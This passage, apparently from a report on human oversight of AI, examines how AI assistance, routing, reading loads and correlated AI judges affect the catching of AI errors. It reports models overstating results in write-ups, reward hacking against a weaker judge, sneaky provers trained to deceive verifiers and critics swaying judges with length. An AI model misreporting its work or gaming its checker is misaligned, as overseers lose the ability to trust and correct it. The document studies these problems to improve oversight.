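Shi and colleagues adapted the two kinds of assistance from Xu's study. In one, people saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, with a short argument for each. In the other, Gemini divided the task into parts and suggested answers to the parts for which its confidence was high. The percentages below for items the AI got right come from the same calculation as the 76 percent above.

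| AI compared | What people saw | All items (% right) | AI right (% right) | AI wrong (% right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet | No assistance | 62.5 | 76 | 36.7 |
| Sonnet | Candidate answers | 61.7 | 84 | 20.6 |
| Gemini | No assistance | 62.5 | 78 | 36.2 |
| Gemini | Subtasks | 64.5 | 89 | 21.8 |

With Gemini's subtasks, people were right more often overall, but they corrected Gemini's errors on only 8 of every 100 items, down from 13. The extra right answers came on items that Gemini could already answer. Reviewers' accuracy alone would therefore suggest that oversight had improved, even though people made fewer of the corrections that made them worth consulting.

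The researchers showed the candidate answers in random order and hid Sonnet's confidence in each, to discourage people from simply following the AI. Still, when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong and the right one was also on the list, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11 percent of the time on one set of deception items and 16 percent of the time on the preferred replies. They could not see the ranking, so the arguments probably persuaded them.

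In one conversation, an AI assistant told a user that people in the user's demographic were less likely to have an eating disorder, which assumed the user was male. When asked directly about the user's gender, the assistant said it had no information. All three unassisted people recognised this reply as deceptive. Of the three who saw Sonnet's list of candidate answers, two judged the reply honest, even though the list included the argument that the assistant had already assumed a gender.

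In another case, an AI trading agent told its manager about an insider tip, and the reference answer is that the message was honest. Three unassisted people agreed, but three who had seen Sonnet's arguments all called it deceptive, with less confidence than the first group. Shi and colleagues think the assisted group had doubts but followed the AI anyway. These cases are among the largest effects in the study, so they show how assistance can mislead people but not how often it does.

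The subtask method was supposed to leave the uncertain parts to people. On a set of questions about cultural knowledge, however, Gemini answered 96 percent of the subtasks. People could change any of its answers, but they were mostly reviewing its work instead of working out the problem themselves.

#### Unsafe plans for a robot

The robot plans show how losing human corrections could affect safety. Unassisted people correctly refused detailed plans for unsafe tasks 89.7 percent of the time, compared with 81.2 percent with candidate answers and 84.9 percent with subtasks. Out of every 100 unsafe plans, people would therefore approve about 19 with candidate answers and 15 with subtasks, instead of 10 when working alone. With assistance, they became more accurate on safe plans, so average accuracy across all plans would understate the decline on unsafe ones.

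Only 11 people provided the unassisted judgements of the robot plans in this comparison, so if several of them happened to be unusually cautious, that could account for much of the difference. The records also don't show that the researchers assigned people to conditions at random, in this dataset or any other, so Shi and colleagues present the differences as associations. The fall in corrections across the whole study is more credible because it is large and appears with both kinds of assistance. It also agrees with the fact-checking experiments, in which seeing the AI's reasoning and verdict had a similar effect.

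#### Where help paid off

Results varied greatly between datasets. Both methods raised accuracy by more than 30 percentage points on questions about when laws or medical guidance treat groups of people differently. On the test items in that dataset, unassisted people were right 38 percent of the time and Sonnet 84 percent. As with the weaker radiologists, people may have improved by following a more accurate AI without noticing its errors.

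On web research, the candidate answers reduced accuracy by 26 points. The model could not search the web when it wrote them, although it could when the researchers measured its own accuracy. Some people may have picked a candidate answer instead of looking the question up.

### Errors that people could have corrected

Shi and colleagues tested routing in 260 configurations, each combining a dataset, a way of measuring confidence, a way of adjusting it, and a pairing of people with a model. Even when they picked the routing rule that did best on the test data in each configuration, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the people or the model alone, whichever was better.

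That average weights every configuration equally, regardless of dataset size. Weighting every item equally instead gives a slightly better result. Sonnet alone was right on 67.0 percent of the test items, and the best rule for combining it with unassisted people reached 68.0 percent. Always making the right choice between Sonnet's answer and the people's would have reached 79.1 percent, so the rule gained about 1 of the 12 available percentage points.

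Routing needs a measure of confidence that separates right answers from wrong ones. When one right and one wrong answer are picked at random, Sonnet's stated confidence is higher for the right one 73 percent of the time, and Gemini's is higher 68 percent of the time. For people, agreement among the three raters was higher for the right answer only 64 percent of the time. Chance would give 50 percent. Adjusting confidence scores to match average accuracy doesn't solve this problem, because an AI that is right 65 percent of the time could report 65 percent confidence on every item, which wouldn't show which ones it got wrong.

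Some rules rarely or never relied on people. One of the rules for Gemini used the AI's answer on every item, so it missed all 418 errors that people would have corrected. Another relied on people for only 54 of 3,163 items. These rules look safe when judged by average accuracy because they do about as well as the AI alone, but they leave human oversight with little or no effect.

The missed corrections were concentrated in the datasets that matter most for safety. The researchers compared a rule based on how consistently the AI answered with two versions of one based on the content of the question. Corrections that all three missed made up about 59 percent of those available on the robot plans and two sets of deception items, but only 3 or 4 percent on the other five datasets. When Sonnet judged an unsafe robot plan, it often gave the same wrong answer five times out of five. Because its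 answers were unanimous, the AI's verdict stood in 39 cases where people had correctly refused.

This is different from the blind spot that claim 2 predicts. People were good at recognising unsafe plans, and they would have corrected these errors if the system had used their answers. The system accepted the errors because it relied on the AI's confidence, and the AI was confident in its wrong answers.

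Knowing how people and the AI differ on a particular task might work better. People and Sonnet disagreed 66 times about robot plans with clearly specified objects and actions. People were right in 49 of those cases, mostly because they refused unsafe plans that Sonnet accepted.

It also matters how harmful each kind of mistake is. In reports by AI trading agents, people correctly cleared 31 honest messages that Sonnet had flagged as deceptive, but they also cleared 4 deceptive messages that Sonnet had correctly flagged. Siding with people in these cases would improve accuracy, but an overseer might accept 31 false alarms to catch 4 deceptions.

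The researchers found these patterns after seeing the results, and earlier patterns did not transfer well. When they described the human and AI strengths from Xu's study to GPT-5.4-mini and asked it to route the new items, the results averaged about a point worse than using GPT-5.4-mini's own answers for every item.

Combining assistance with routing did not solve the problem either. People who had worked through Gemini's subtasks reported more confidence, so the routing rule used their answers more often, but the combined answers were about half a point less accurate than with unassisted people, a difference that could be due to chance.

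### Hard items and ordinary reviewers

These detection rates all come from unusually difficult material. Shi and colleagues kept only datasets on which a screening model scored below 70 percent, since combining two sources achieves little when one is nearly perfect. They most often rejected a dataset because the AI already did too well, as on a test of finding hidden flaws in computer code, where it scored 95.8 percent. The results therefore can't show what share of errors people miss across all the work an AI overseer might do. They also depend on the models tested, and the strongest models of late 2026 may fail less often and in different places.

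The participants were online workers, who probably knew little about organic chemistry or the rules that an AI agent had to follow. Specialists would surely do better on some of the questions, but expertise does not guarantee a high detection rate. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors for experts to find in the output of an AI that rates teaching videos. The experts noticed 44 percent of the errors and wrongly objected to 10 percent of the correct outputs.

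The experts revised their own ratings in 21 percent of cases with planted errors and 17 percent of cases without. The low revision rate is not necessarily a failure, because an expert whose rating was already right had no reason to change it. But an organisation has to record experts' objections separately, because a reviewer may notice that the AI is wrong without changing the final rating.

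## What AI in use shows

In the oversight experiments, researchers chose the tasks and already knew the right answers. Records of ordinary use cover far more work and show which tasks people give to AI, but they rarely show which outputs were wrong.

Usage data only partly support the idea that people adopted AI first for work they can check in seconds, which would make blind spots rare so far. In the June edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) sorted conversations with its Claude models by what Claude produced. The most common outputs were explanations (17 percent), documents and reports (15 percent) and guidance (11 percent). Code and other technical work made up about a sixth.

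A person can see in seconds whether a draft email says what she meant, but emails were only 7 percent of work conversations. Documents and reports, which can take far longer to check, were 20 percent. Explanations may be harder still to check, because people usually ask for one when they don't know the subject, so they often can't tell whether a clear explanation is true.

The index doesn't measure how people check Claude's output, but it does rate how much Claude decides for itself, from 1 to 5. Calculations, translations and short answers to questions scored lowest, and apps, websites, games and presentations scored highest. These ratings are a poor guide to how easily people can check the output. Translation leaves little to decide, but people who need a translation often can't read one of the two languages. Designing a web page involves many more decisions, and clients can see at once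 whether they like the result, but not whether it is secure.

How people use the AI matters as well as what they use it for. The median chat that produced a blog post or article had 13 rounds of back-and-forth. In Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for longer autonomous work, the median session with the same output had a single human prompt. A user has many chances to notice a mistake over 13 rounds. After a single prompt, catching one depends on how carefully she reads the result, and the data don't cover how carefully users read.

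Overseeing AI is harder when the work is more complex. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* describes an analysis of two million records from November 2025, in which Claude succeeded less often as tasks became more complex. In Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026), the Anthropic economist Peter McCrory says that Claude can produce an overview of research in minutes, but that the overview's value depends on the user's expertise in evaluating it.

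The real decline in success may have been steeper. Anthropic derived the success rates by asking Claude about each conversation, so an error that neither the user nor Claude noticed would probably count as a success. Such errors are likely more common in complex work.

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026), data analysis accounted for 33.7 percent of scientists' Claude sessions and 48.1 percent of their Claude Code sessions, but only about 27.6 percent of their working time. Scientists in a survey considered generating ideas and gathering data more important to their results than analyzing it. This fits the verifier's law fairly well, since a scientist can rerun an analysis in minutes but may wait years to learn whether an idea was good. But rerunning an analysis won't reveal that the AI excluded the wrong patients.

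### Code that nobody has time to read

Software is the clearest case of AI output outgrowing the time people have to check it. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (2026) takes that figure from the company's securities filing, which also puts the code each engineer contributes per day at more than 45 times its 2024 level. According to the filing, engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing it line by line. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. People supervised this work, but the estimate relies on ratings from Anthropic's own models.

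*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) concludes that human attention now limits what the company's AI agents can achieve. By August, agents that employees ran interactively were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that agents spent 80 percent of the elapsed time in sessions waiting for a person.

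The study also estimates how long a person would need to read everything her agents write in a week. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, gives the figures by department:

| Department | Reading time (hours) | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
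| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

An engineer reading for 40 hours at 250 words a minute would get through about 9 percent of the agents' output. That output includes everything the agents write, some of which presumably never reaches the finished product, but checking code properly takes much longer than reading it.

As with the enormous contract, Anthropic's engineers miss things because they can't look at most of the code. Claim 2 doesn't explain what they miss, since they are among the people best able to judge code.

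They have responded partly by building tools to manage the agents. The share of sessions that employees devoted to planning, monitoring and reviewing agents' work, or to similar tasks, rose from 10 to 22 percent. Hochstein mentions an agent that sorts other agents' requests by urgency and one that reviews another agent's output. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that nobody on the Claude Code team keeps a complete picture of the code in mind, and that one proposed change went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. A person could hardly have taken part in each round. If the reviewing agent has the same weaknesses as the writing agent, as Sonnet and Gemini made many of the same errors, later rounds may catch little that the first missed.

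*How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, a set of notes on an earlier staff study, reports that between February and August 2025, the average complexity of Claude Code tasks rose from 3.2 to 3.8 on a five-point scale, while the number of human turns per task fell from 6.2 to 4.1. The drop in turns could mean that Claude needed less correction, that people were paying less attention, or both. The engineers worried that relying on Claude might erode the technical skills they need to supervise it. Anthropic has also hired fewer beginners, whose share of new technical staff fell from 27 to 9 percent, so the loss of junior work in Catalini and colleagues' model may be a real problem at the company.

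### Defects that turn up later

If people were missing many errors in AI-written code, some should surface later. Wilmers and colleagues looked for them by comparing code that agents wrote with code that people wrote themselves, matching code that the same person had submitted in the same month to the same part of the codebase. In a Korean-language summary, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (roughly, "Employment changes inside Anthropic"), Park (2026) reports no difference in how often engineers deleted or reversed the two kinds of code.

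This evidence is reassuring and better than most on the subject. The matching rules out the possibility that careless engineers use agents more, but engineers may still give agents the easier jobs, which would make the agents' code look better than it is.

The measures also include only the defects that somebody found. Suppose people's own code has 10 defects in every 1,000 changes, and engineers find 80 percent of them within three months. If the agents' code has 16 defects and engineers find only 50 percent, they will fix 8 in each case. The measured rates are the same, but 2 defects remain in people's code and 8 in the agents' code. People know what their own code is supposed to do, so they may well notice more of its faults than they would in code they have barely read.

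Tests on benchmarks suggest that some of these defects would be easy to find by rerunning old tests. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agent Debt Is Broken Behavior, Not Messy Code* (2026) describes two studies in which agents solved fewer tasks when they built on other agents' code than when they built on people's. Standard measures of code tidiness did not explain the gap. In one of the studies, SWE-Maintain, two-thirds of the agent-built starting points already failed tests from earlier stages, so the agents had broken things that used to work. When the inherited code passed those tests, the disadvantage was indistinguishable from zero.

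AI can also do work that people lack the patience for but can still check in a simple way. The State of AI reports that in April 2026 an Anthropic engineer asked Claude to deal with a stubborn class of errors in an API, an interface that lets programs communicate. Claude made over 800 fixes, and the errors became a thousand times rarer. The engineer estimated that the work would have taken a person four years, partly because people struggle to keep so much unfamiliar material in mind. Reviewing 800 fixes one by one would be slow, whereas anyone can check whether the error count fell. But the count wouldn't reveal whether a fix had damaged something else.

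### Research without an answer key

Some results in AI research, such as a faster program, are easy to recognise, while others, such as a promising research direction, may take months to confirm. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that this length doubled every four months in METR's original data. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updates the measurements with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

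The rest of their title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Cost is one likely reason. An evaluator would have to pay for 3,200 hours of expert work to time two skilled people on 50 tasks that each take 32 hours. Tasks without a definite answer also need an expert to judge every attempt.

The models did much worse on tasks of that second kind. Newsroom America describes a test in which models designed new evaluations for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The staff recognised these failures, so they don't amount to a blind spot. But METR's researchers design evaluations for a living, and a less experienced team might have accepted some of the bad evaluations.

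OpenAI's records of its own research show a similar unevenness. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives an estimated success rate of 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models. In October, agents completed without human help 35 percent of tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, up from 13 percent in March. Monitoring a training run is a form of checking, so AI is taking over some of the checking as well as the work being checked. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) stated that people still judge which ideas and results to pursue.

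Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a machine has to score them, and so overstate what AI can do in messier work. Naam calculates that extrapolating from METR's benchmark gives a task length 33 times the length at which OpenAI's agents actually succeed 80 percent of the time. The exact ratio depends on debatable conversions between measures, and the agents are improving quickly on both kinds of task. Still, a manager who knows how well an AI performs where scoring is easy could badly overestimate it where scoring is hard, and would have few scores to check her estimate against.

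#### What happened when experts checked

In two evaluations, people closely examined long pieces of AI research. Epoch AI, a research group, asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human-designed one they had not seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that, despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups.

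Epoch could detect the models' overstatement because it had measured the gain itself and had a human method to compare it with. A research manager usually has neither. If she reads only the write-up, she gets an inflated account of the results, but if she reruns the experiments, she loses some of the time the AI saved her. The overstatement is more worrying for oversight than the models' weak results, because a company that knows its AI has failed can ignore the output.

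Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents two research questions that human researchers had answered but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had answered the questions rejected both results. Their verdicts show that experts can recognise inadequate AI research when they have already worked through the same problem, which made them nearly ideal reviewers. No such reviewers exist for a question that nobody has answered. Two rejections are also far too few to estimate a detection rate, and because neither result was sound, they don't show whether the reviewers would have accepted good work.

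Outsiders may also lack access to the evidence they need, however skilled they are. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to withhold confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers can't retrace how it reached them. Even with access, METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained uncertain how to put it together.

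### When time reveals the misses

Breast-cancer screening is a useful contrast because AI there makes up for a weakness in human perception, and many of the mistakes become apparent over time. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as usual. In the other, an AI scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas, then one radiologist usually read it, or two if the score was among the highest.

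In one trial, radiologists with AI detected 80.5 percent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 percent for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Interim results had already shown that AI reduced reading work by 44 percent, according to ecancer's report.

Researchers can calculate these percentages because some missed cancers cause symptoms before the next screening, and the trial counts them as misses once doctors diagnose them. A radiologist who overlooks a faint shadow may never know it, but a year or two later the programme can count how many women had a cancer that screening did not find. This is too late to help those women, but soon enough for a hospital to drop an AI that makes screening worse. The problem described in claim 2 harms oversight least here, because people who can't reliably catch an individual error can still find out how often the whole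 system fails.

The feedback covers only one kind of mistake. For every 100 cancers in the group without AI, radiologists found about 74 at screening, and the other 26 were diagnosed between screenings. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12 percent less common in the AI group, or about 23. If those 23 were 19.5 percent of that group's total, radiologists using AI found about 95 at screening. That is roughly 21 more cancers found at screening, but only 3 fewer diagnosed between screenings, and that reduction could be due to chance.

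The next screening would probably have caught many of the extra cancers, so those women benefited from earlier treatment. Others may have grown so slowly that they would never have caused harm. A biopsy confirms that such a tumour is cancer, and the radiologist's verdict is recorded as correct, though the patient had treatment she didn't need. Neither she nor her doctor can ever know this, so researchers can estimate how common it is only by following large groups of women for many years.

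The trial also measured radiologists and AI working together, so it can't show what share of the AI's errors the radiologists caught. It can't show whether the two together did better than the AI would have alone either, which complementarity requires.

### Warnings that wait for a reader

AI systems that search for security flaws also do something people do badly, since many of the flaws they find have survived years of human review. Checking a single report can be fairly easy if the AI supplies an input that crashes the program, because a maintainer can run it to confirm the crash. She then has to decide how serious the flaw is and write a fix that doesn't break anything else.

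The difficulty is the number of reports. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) describes the security firm VulnCheck's critical review of Anthropic's public ledger of AI-found flaws. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. About 4 percent of the total were recorded as fixed. If the maintainers together could deal with 50 reports a week, the rest would take nearly two years, even if no new ones arrived.

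Some unfixed reports may be recent, others may describe trivial flaws, and maintainers may have fixed a few without anyone updating the ledger, so an unfixed report isn't necessarily wrong or neglected. But until somebody checks the reports, nobody can tell which are false alarms and which describe dangerous flaws.

This backlog is less dangerous than unread AI code. An unread report leaves the software with a flaw it already had. An agent's change to a program takes effect even if nobody reads it, and any mistakes in it are new. A maintainer who clears her queue by letting an AI write and approve the fixes replaces unread reports with unread code.

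### Errors missing from the data

A log of corrections omits errors that nobody noticed, so a low count can mean either good work or poor checking. In mammography, missed cancers can come to light later, when patients fall ill. In other work, two people who check separately can sometimes estimate how many errors both have missed. Suppose one reviewer finds 20 errors in a large piece of AI-written code and another finds 15, including 5 that the first also found. The second reviewer caught a quarter of the errors the first one found. If she also caught a quarter of all the errors, the code contains 60. The reviewers found 30 between them, so both would have missed the other 30.

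That estimate depends on the assumption that the two reviewers miss errors independently. If both notice the obvious mistakes and overlook the subtle ones, they will agree too often and the estimate will be too low. If they find exactly the same errors, they will conclude that none remain. The method is therefore weakest for errors that people in general find hard to spot, which are the errors most relevant to the worry about complement training.

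Developers did not train any of these systems specifically to improve the joint results of humans and AI. General-purpose models such as Claude learn from human text, people's ratings and automatic scores, while the mammography system learned to recognise cancer. The usage data show which work people give to such systems and how much of it they have time to check, but not whether an AI trained to complement Anthropic's engineers would leave more or fewer unnoticed defects in the company's code.

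## Ways to keep complementary work checkable, and what they cost

A developer who wants people to notice an AI's errors may have to accept that it makes more of them. Suppose two models attempt the same 100 hard tasks. Model A gets 90 right, and reviewers catch 30 percent of its errors. Model B gets 85 right, but reviewers find its work easier to follow and catch 70 percent of its errors.

| | Model A | Model B |
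|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 90 | 85 |
| Errors caught | 3 | 10.5 |
| Unseen errors | 7 | 4.5 |

Suppose a right answer scores 1, a caught error scores 0 and an unseen error scores −*K*, where *K* is now the harm an unseen error does. Model A scores 90 − 7*K* and model B scores 85 − 4.5*K*, so B is better when *K* is above 2. *K* may well be below 2 for advertising slogans, but it could be in the thousands for safety assessments. A company that isn't liable for the damage will probably act as if *K* were lower than it is.

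The comparison also depends on how many of the errors they catch people can repair. If they can repair half, A ends up with 91.5 right answers and B with 90.25, and B is better when *K* exceeds 0.5. If they can repair more than two-thirds, B is better even when unseen errors do no extra harm.

### A penalty for unseen errors

A developer could train an AI to maximise this score directly:

Pr(right) − *K* · Pr(wrong and accepted).

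The AI could then improve its score by getting more answers right, making its mistakes easier to spot, or withholding doubtful answers. Suppose reviewers accept whatever the AI submits, a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer loses *K* points, and a withheld answer scores 0. If an answer's chance of being right is *p*, submitting it scores *p* − (1 − *p*)*K* on average, which is positive only when *p* is above *K*/(1 + *K*). With *K* at 2, the AI should withhold any answer that is less than two-thirds likely to be right.

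Calculating the penalty requires labels showing which accepted answers are wrong. These labels are scarce on hard tasks, and reviewers' verdicts can't replace them. If reviewers accept every right answer, they will approve 97 of model A's answers, including the 7 errors they miss, and 89.5 of model B's. Training on their approval would favour A by 7.5 points, although A is only 5 points more accurate.

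The developer would also need about 1,350 tasks with known answers for each model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between 7 and 4.5 unseen errors per 100 tasks. She could find that many in school mathematics but not in long-range business planning.

### Training for a weaker checker

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) tried to build something like model B for school mathematics. They call a solution legible if its reasoning is clear and easy to check. They first trained a language model only to get the right answer. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds per solution, judged them more slowly and less accurately than the model's solutions from before this training. The decline was greatest on problems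 the model couldn't reliably solve, where checking matters most.

The researchers then trained two models against each other. A "prover" writes solutions, and a much smaller "verifier" estimates whether each one is right. The prover is randomly told to be either helpful or sneaky. In both roles it earns reward for solutions that the verifier rates as likely to be right, but the solutions must be correct in the helpful role and wrong in the sneaky role. After each round, the researchers retrain the verifier on a mixture that includes the latest sneaky solutions. The verifier gets harder to fool, and the helpful prover has to write solutions that the retrained verifier will accept.

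Although no person judged solutions during training, people became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful ones. By the end of training, the helpful solutions were as legible as the original model's, and more of them were correct. But the training also made the model skilled at deception, because the helpful and sneaky provers are the same model with different instructions. In a pilot study with some design flaws, people became worse at spotting errors in sneaky solutions as training went on.

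The method also reduced accuracy, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the legible model got about 60 percent of problems right, compared with 80 percent for the model trained only for correctness. At the detection rates of models A and B, the legible model would leave 12 unseen errors per 100 problems instead of 14, and would be worth using only if *K* exceeded 10.

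The gap in ability between prover and verifier also matters. Training worked when the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power, but became unstable at a ten-thousandth. When the two were the same size, the verifier stopped getting harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a verifier can be too weak to check anything, which would also limit how far people can oversee systems much more capable than themselves.

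#### Separating the answer from the explanation

Kim and Lee try to avoid the tax by dividing the work between two models, a solver and a translator. They train the solver only to be accurate. The translator then rewrites the solver's solution in a form that a verifier can check, keeping the same answer. On 1,024 test problems, the solver was right 57.0 percent of the time and the translated solutions were right 56.9 percent of the time, compared with 22.3 percent for their version of the older method. The older method may have done so badly partly because its prover had no room to reason before writing its solution.

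These results show that translation preserves the answers. Nobody tested whether people could check the translations more easily, and the models were small and old. The translator also has to present the solver's wrong answers, and presenting them persuasively could mislead a reviewer. Kim and Lee therefore lower the translator's reward when it makes a wrong answer convincing. Like the penalty for unseen errors, this requires knowing the right answers.

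As models become more accurate, they may start to reason in ways that weaker checkers can't use. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave weak models the start of a stronger model's reasoning and recorded whether they could reach the right answer from there. Across 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 open models, accuracy correlated at −0.39 with usefulness to weak models. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate but ranked eleventh for usefulness. Kimi-K2-Thinking was among the most accurate and ranked first, so a model can be both accurate and useful to weaker ones. However, its reasoning was long and repetitive, which makes it slower for a human to read.

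*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all publish evidence on whether people can read their models' reasoning. They define and measure legibility differently, so outsiders can't easily compare their models.

Other developers aim for reasoning that a machine can check. *Sequent-Prover* (2026) describes language models trained to turn their reasoning into logical constraints for a solver program to test. As with formal proofs, the weak point is the translation from ordinary language, which the solver can't check.

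Making work easier to read can also increase people's confidence without improving their accuracy. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a display that sets out a task's requirements and an AI agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy hardly changed. The time saved is a benefit if reviewers use it for more checks, though their extra confidence may lead them to stop sooner.

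### Letting AI check AI

A second AI can look for flaws in work that people have no time to read. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied when this helps a weaker judge, also a language model. A stronger model solved programming problems or visual puzzles and argued for its solution, and in some conditions a critic said whether it agreed. The critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five model pairings, by 7 to 16 points on a score that gives right and wrong solutions equal weight. The judges improved mostly by endorsing fewer wrong solutions.

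In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise its objections without testing them. These judges also did less checking after receiving a critique. A lawyer could make the same mistake by noting an AI's objection to a clause without reading the clause. Further rounds of argument added nothing measurable, so a single critique may be enough, which would avoid the extra work of running more.

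Critics can also reduce reward hacking, in which a model learns during training to exploit its judge's mistakes. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model judging its answers. Without a critic, the model learned to exploit the judge, which approved more and more answers while the model's accuracy fell. When the model also learned to criticize its own solutions, the judge stayed reliable for much longer.

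Accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent with the critic, compared with 72.6 percent without it and 77.3 percent when training directly on the right answers. The critic therefore closed about 45 percent of the gap between the other two methods. Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy held up after the peak, because a developer without the right answers wouldn't know when to stop training. This is encouraging evidence that training can discourage unseen errors without the right answers, although the researchers needed those answers to find out that it had worked.

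The critic slowed training and introduced a new way to cheat. In early trials it won almost every debate by writing long arguments, which swayed the judge. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words, which may leave too little room to explain a subtle flaw. An even weaker judge was easier to exploit, but letting the solver reply to the critic made up for this.

People seem to benefit from hearing both sides. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, debate improved human judges' accuracy, while a single AI adviser arguing for one answer did not (accuracy was 51.3 percent before and 48.8 percent after). When groups of people read a debate and took a weighted vote, their accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, a drop that could be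 due to chance.

#### When the checkers make the same mistakes

A second AI is less useful if it misses the same errors as the first. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better reply in each of 400 pairs. Each was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. If two such judges each make 8 errors in 100 cases, both will be wrong on about 5 of them, compared with fewer than 1 if their errors were independent. The second judge would therefore dispute only about 3 of the first one's 8 errors.

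For *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the number of independent judges that would provide as much information is roughly

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

By this measure, the three leading models are equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. A panel of ten smaller open models, with a correlation of 0.21, is equivalent to 3.5. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a similar result for nine AI judges on another task. All nine were wrong on 5.1 percent of the items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item in the whole test.

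Weaker models err more independently of the leading models, with an error correlation of only 0.07, but they also err far more often. The small models that Hossain and colleagues paired with the leading ones were right 66 percent of the time. If a leading judge made 8 errors in 100 verdicts, such a model would dispute about 4 of them, slightly more than a second leading judge would. But it would also dispute about 30 of the 92 correct verdicts, compared with about 3 for the second leading judge, and somebody would have to sort through those false alarms.

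This problem may get worse as AI improves. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models are by comparing how often they agree, *c*obs, with how often they would agree by chance given their accuracy, *c*exp:

κ = (*c*obs − *c*exp)/(1 − *c*exp).

Two models that are each right on 90 percent of yes-or-no questions will agree on 82 percent of them by chance, because both will be right on 81 percent and both wrong on 1 percent. If they actually agree on 91 percent, κ is 0.5. The full version of κ also accounts for how confident the models are and whether they choose the same wrong answer. Among 130 models, the more capable models' mistakes were more alike, even across developers. The researchers could not establish why.

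They also found that AI judges favour models that resemble them, even after allowing for the models' accuracy. A large Qwen model judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71 percent of the time and a large Llama model 67 percent. But on a multiple-choice version of the questions, with known answers, the Llama model scored 51 percent and the smaller Qwen model 41 percent.

Using a different kind of AI doesn't necessarily help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with cheaper models built specifically to make judgements, and found that both made mistakes in the same places. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between three language models, compared with a usual range of 0.1 to 0.3 between people. An AI that reviews its own work is likely to be the least independent checker. In a small study in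 *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), an AI examined its own critique of a research paper and found nothing wrong with it.

Developers could instead train the checking AI to complement the working AI. Goel and colleagues found that a strong model learned more from a weak model's labels when the two made different mistakes, so differences between models are at least useful in training. But a developer needs cases with known answers to find out whether a checker makes different mistakes from the AI it checks. Hossain and colleagues recommend keeping a small trusted set for this purpose.

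### Asking for the human judgement first

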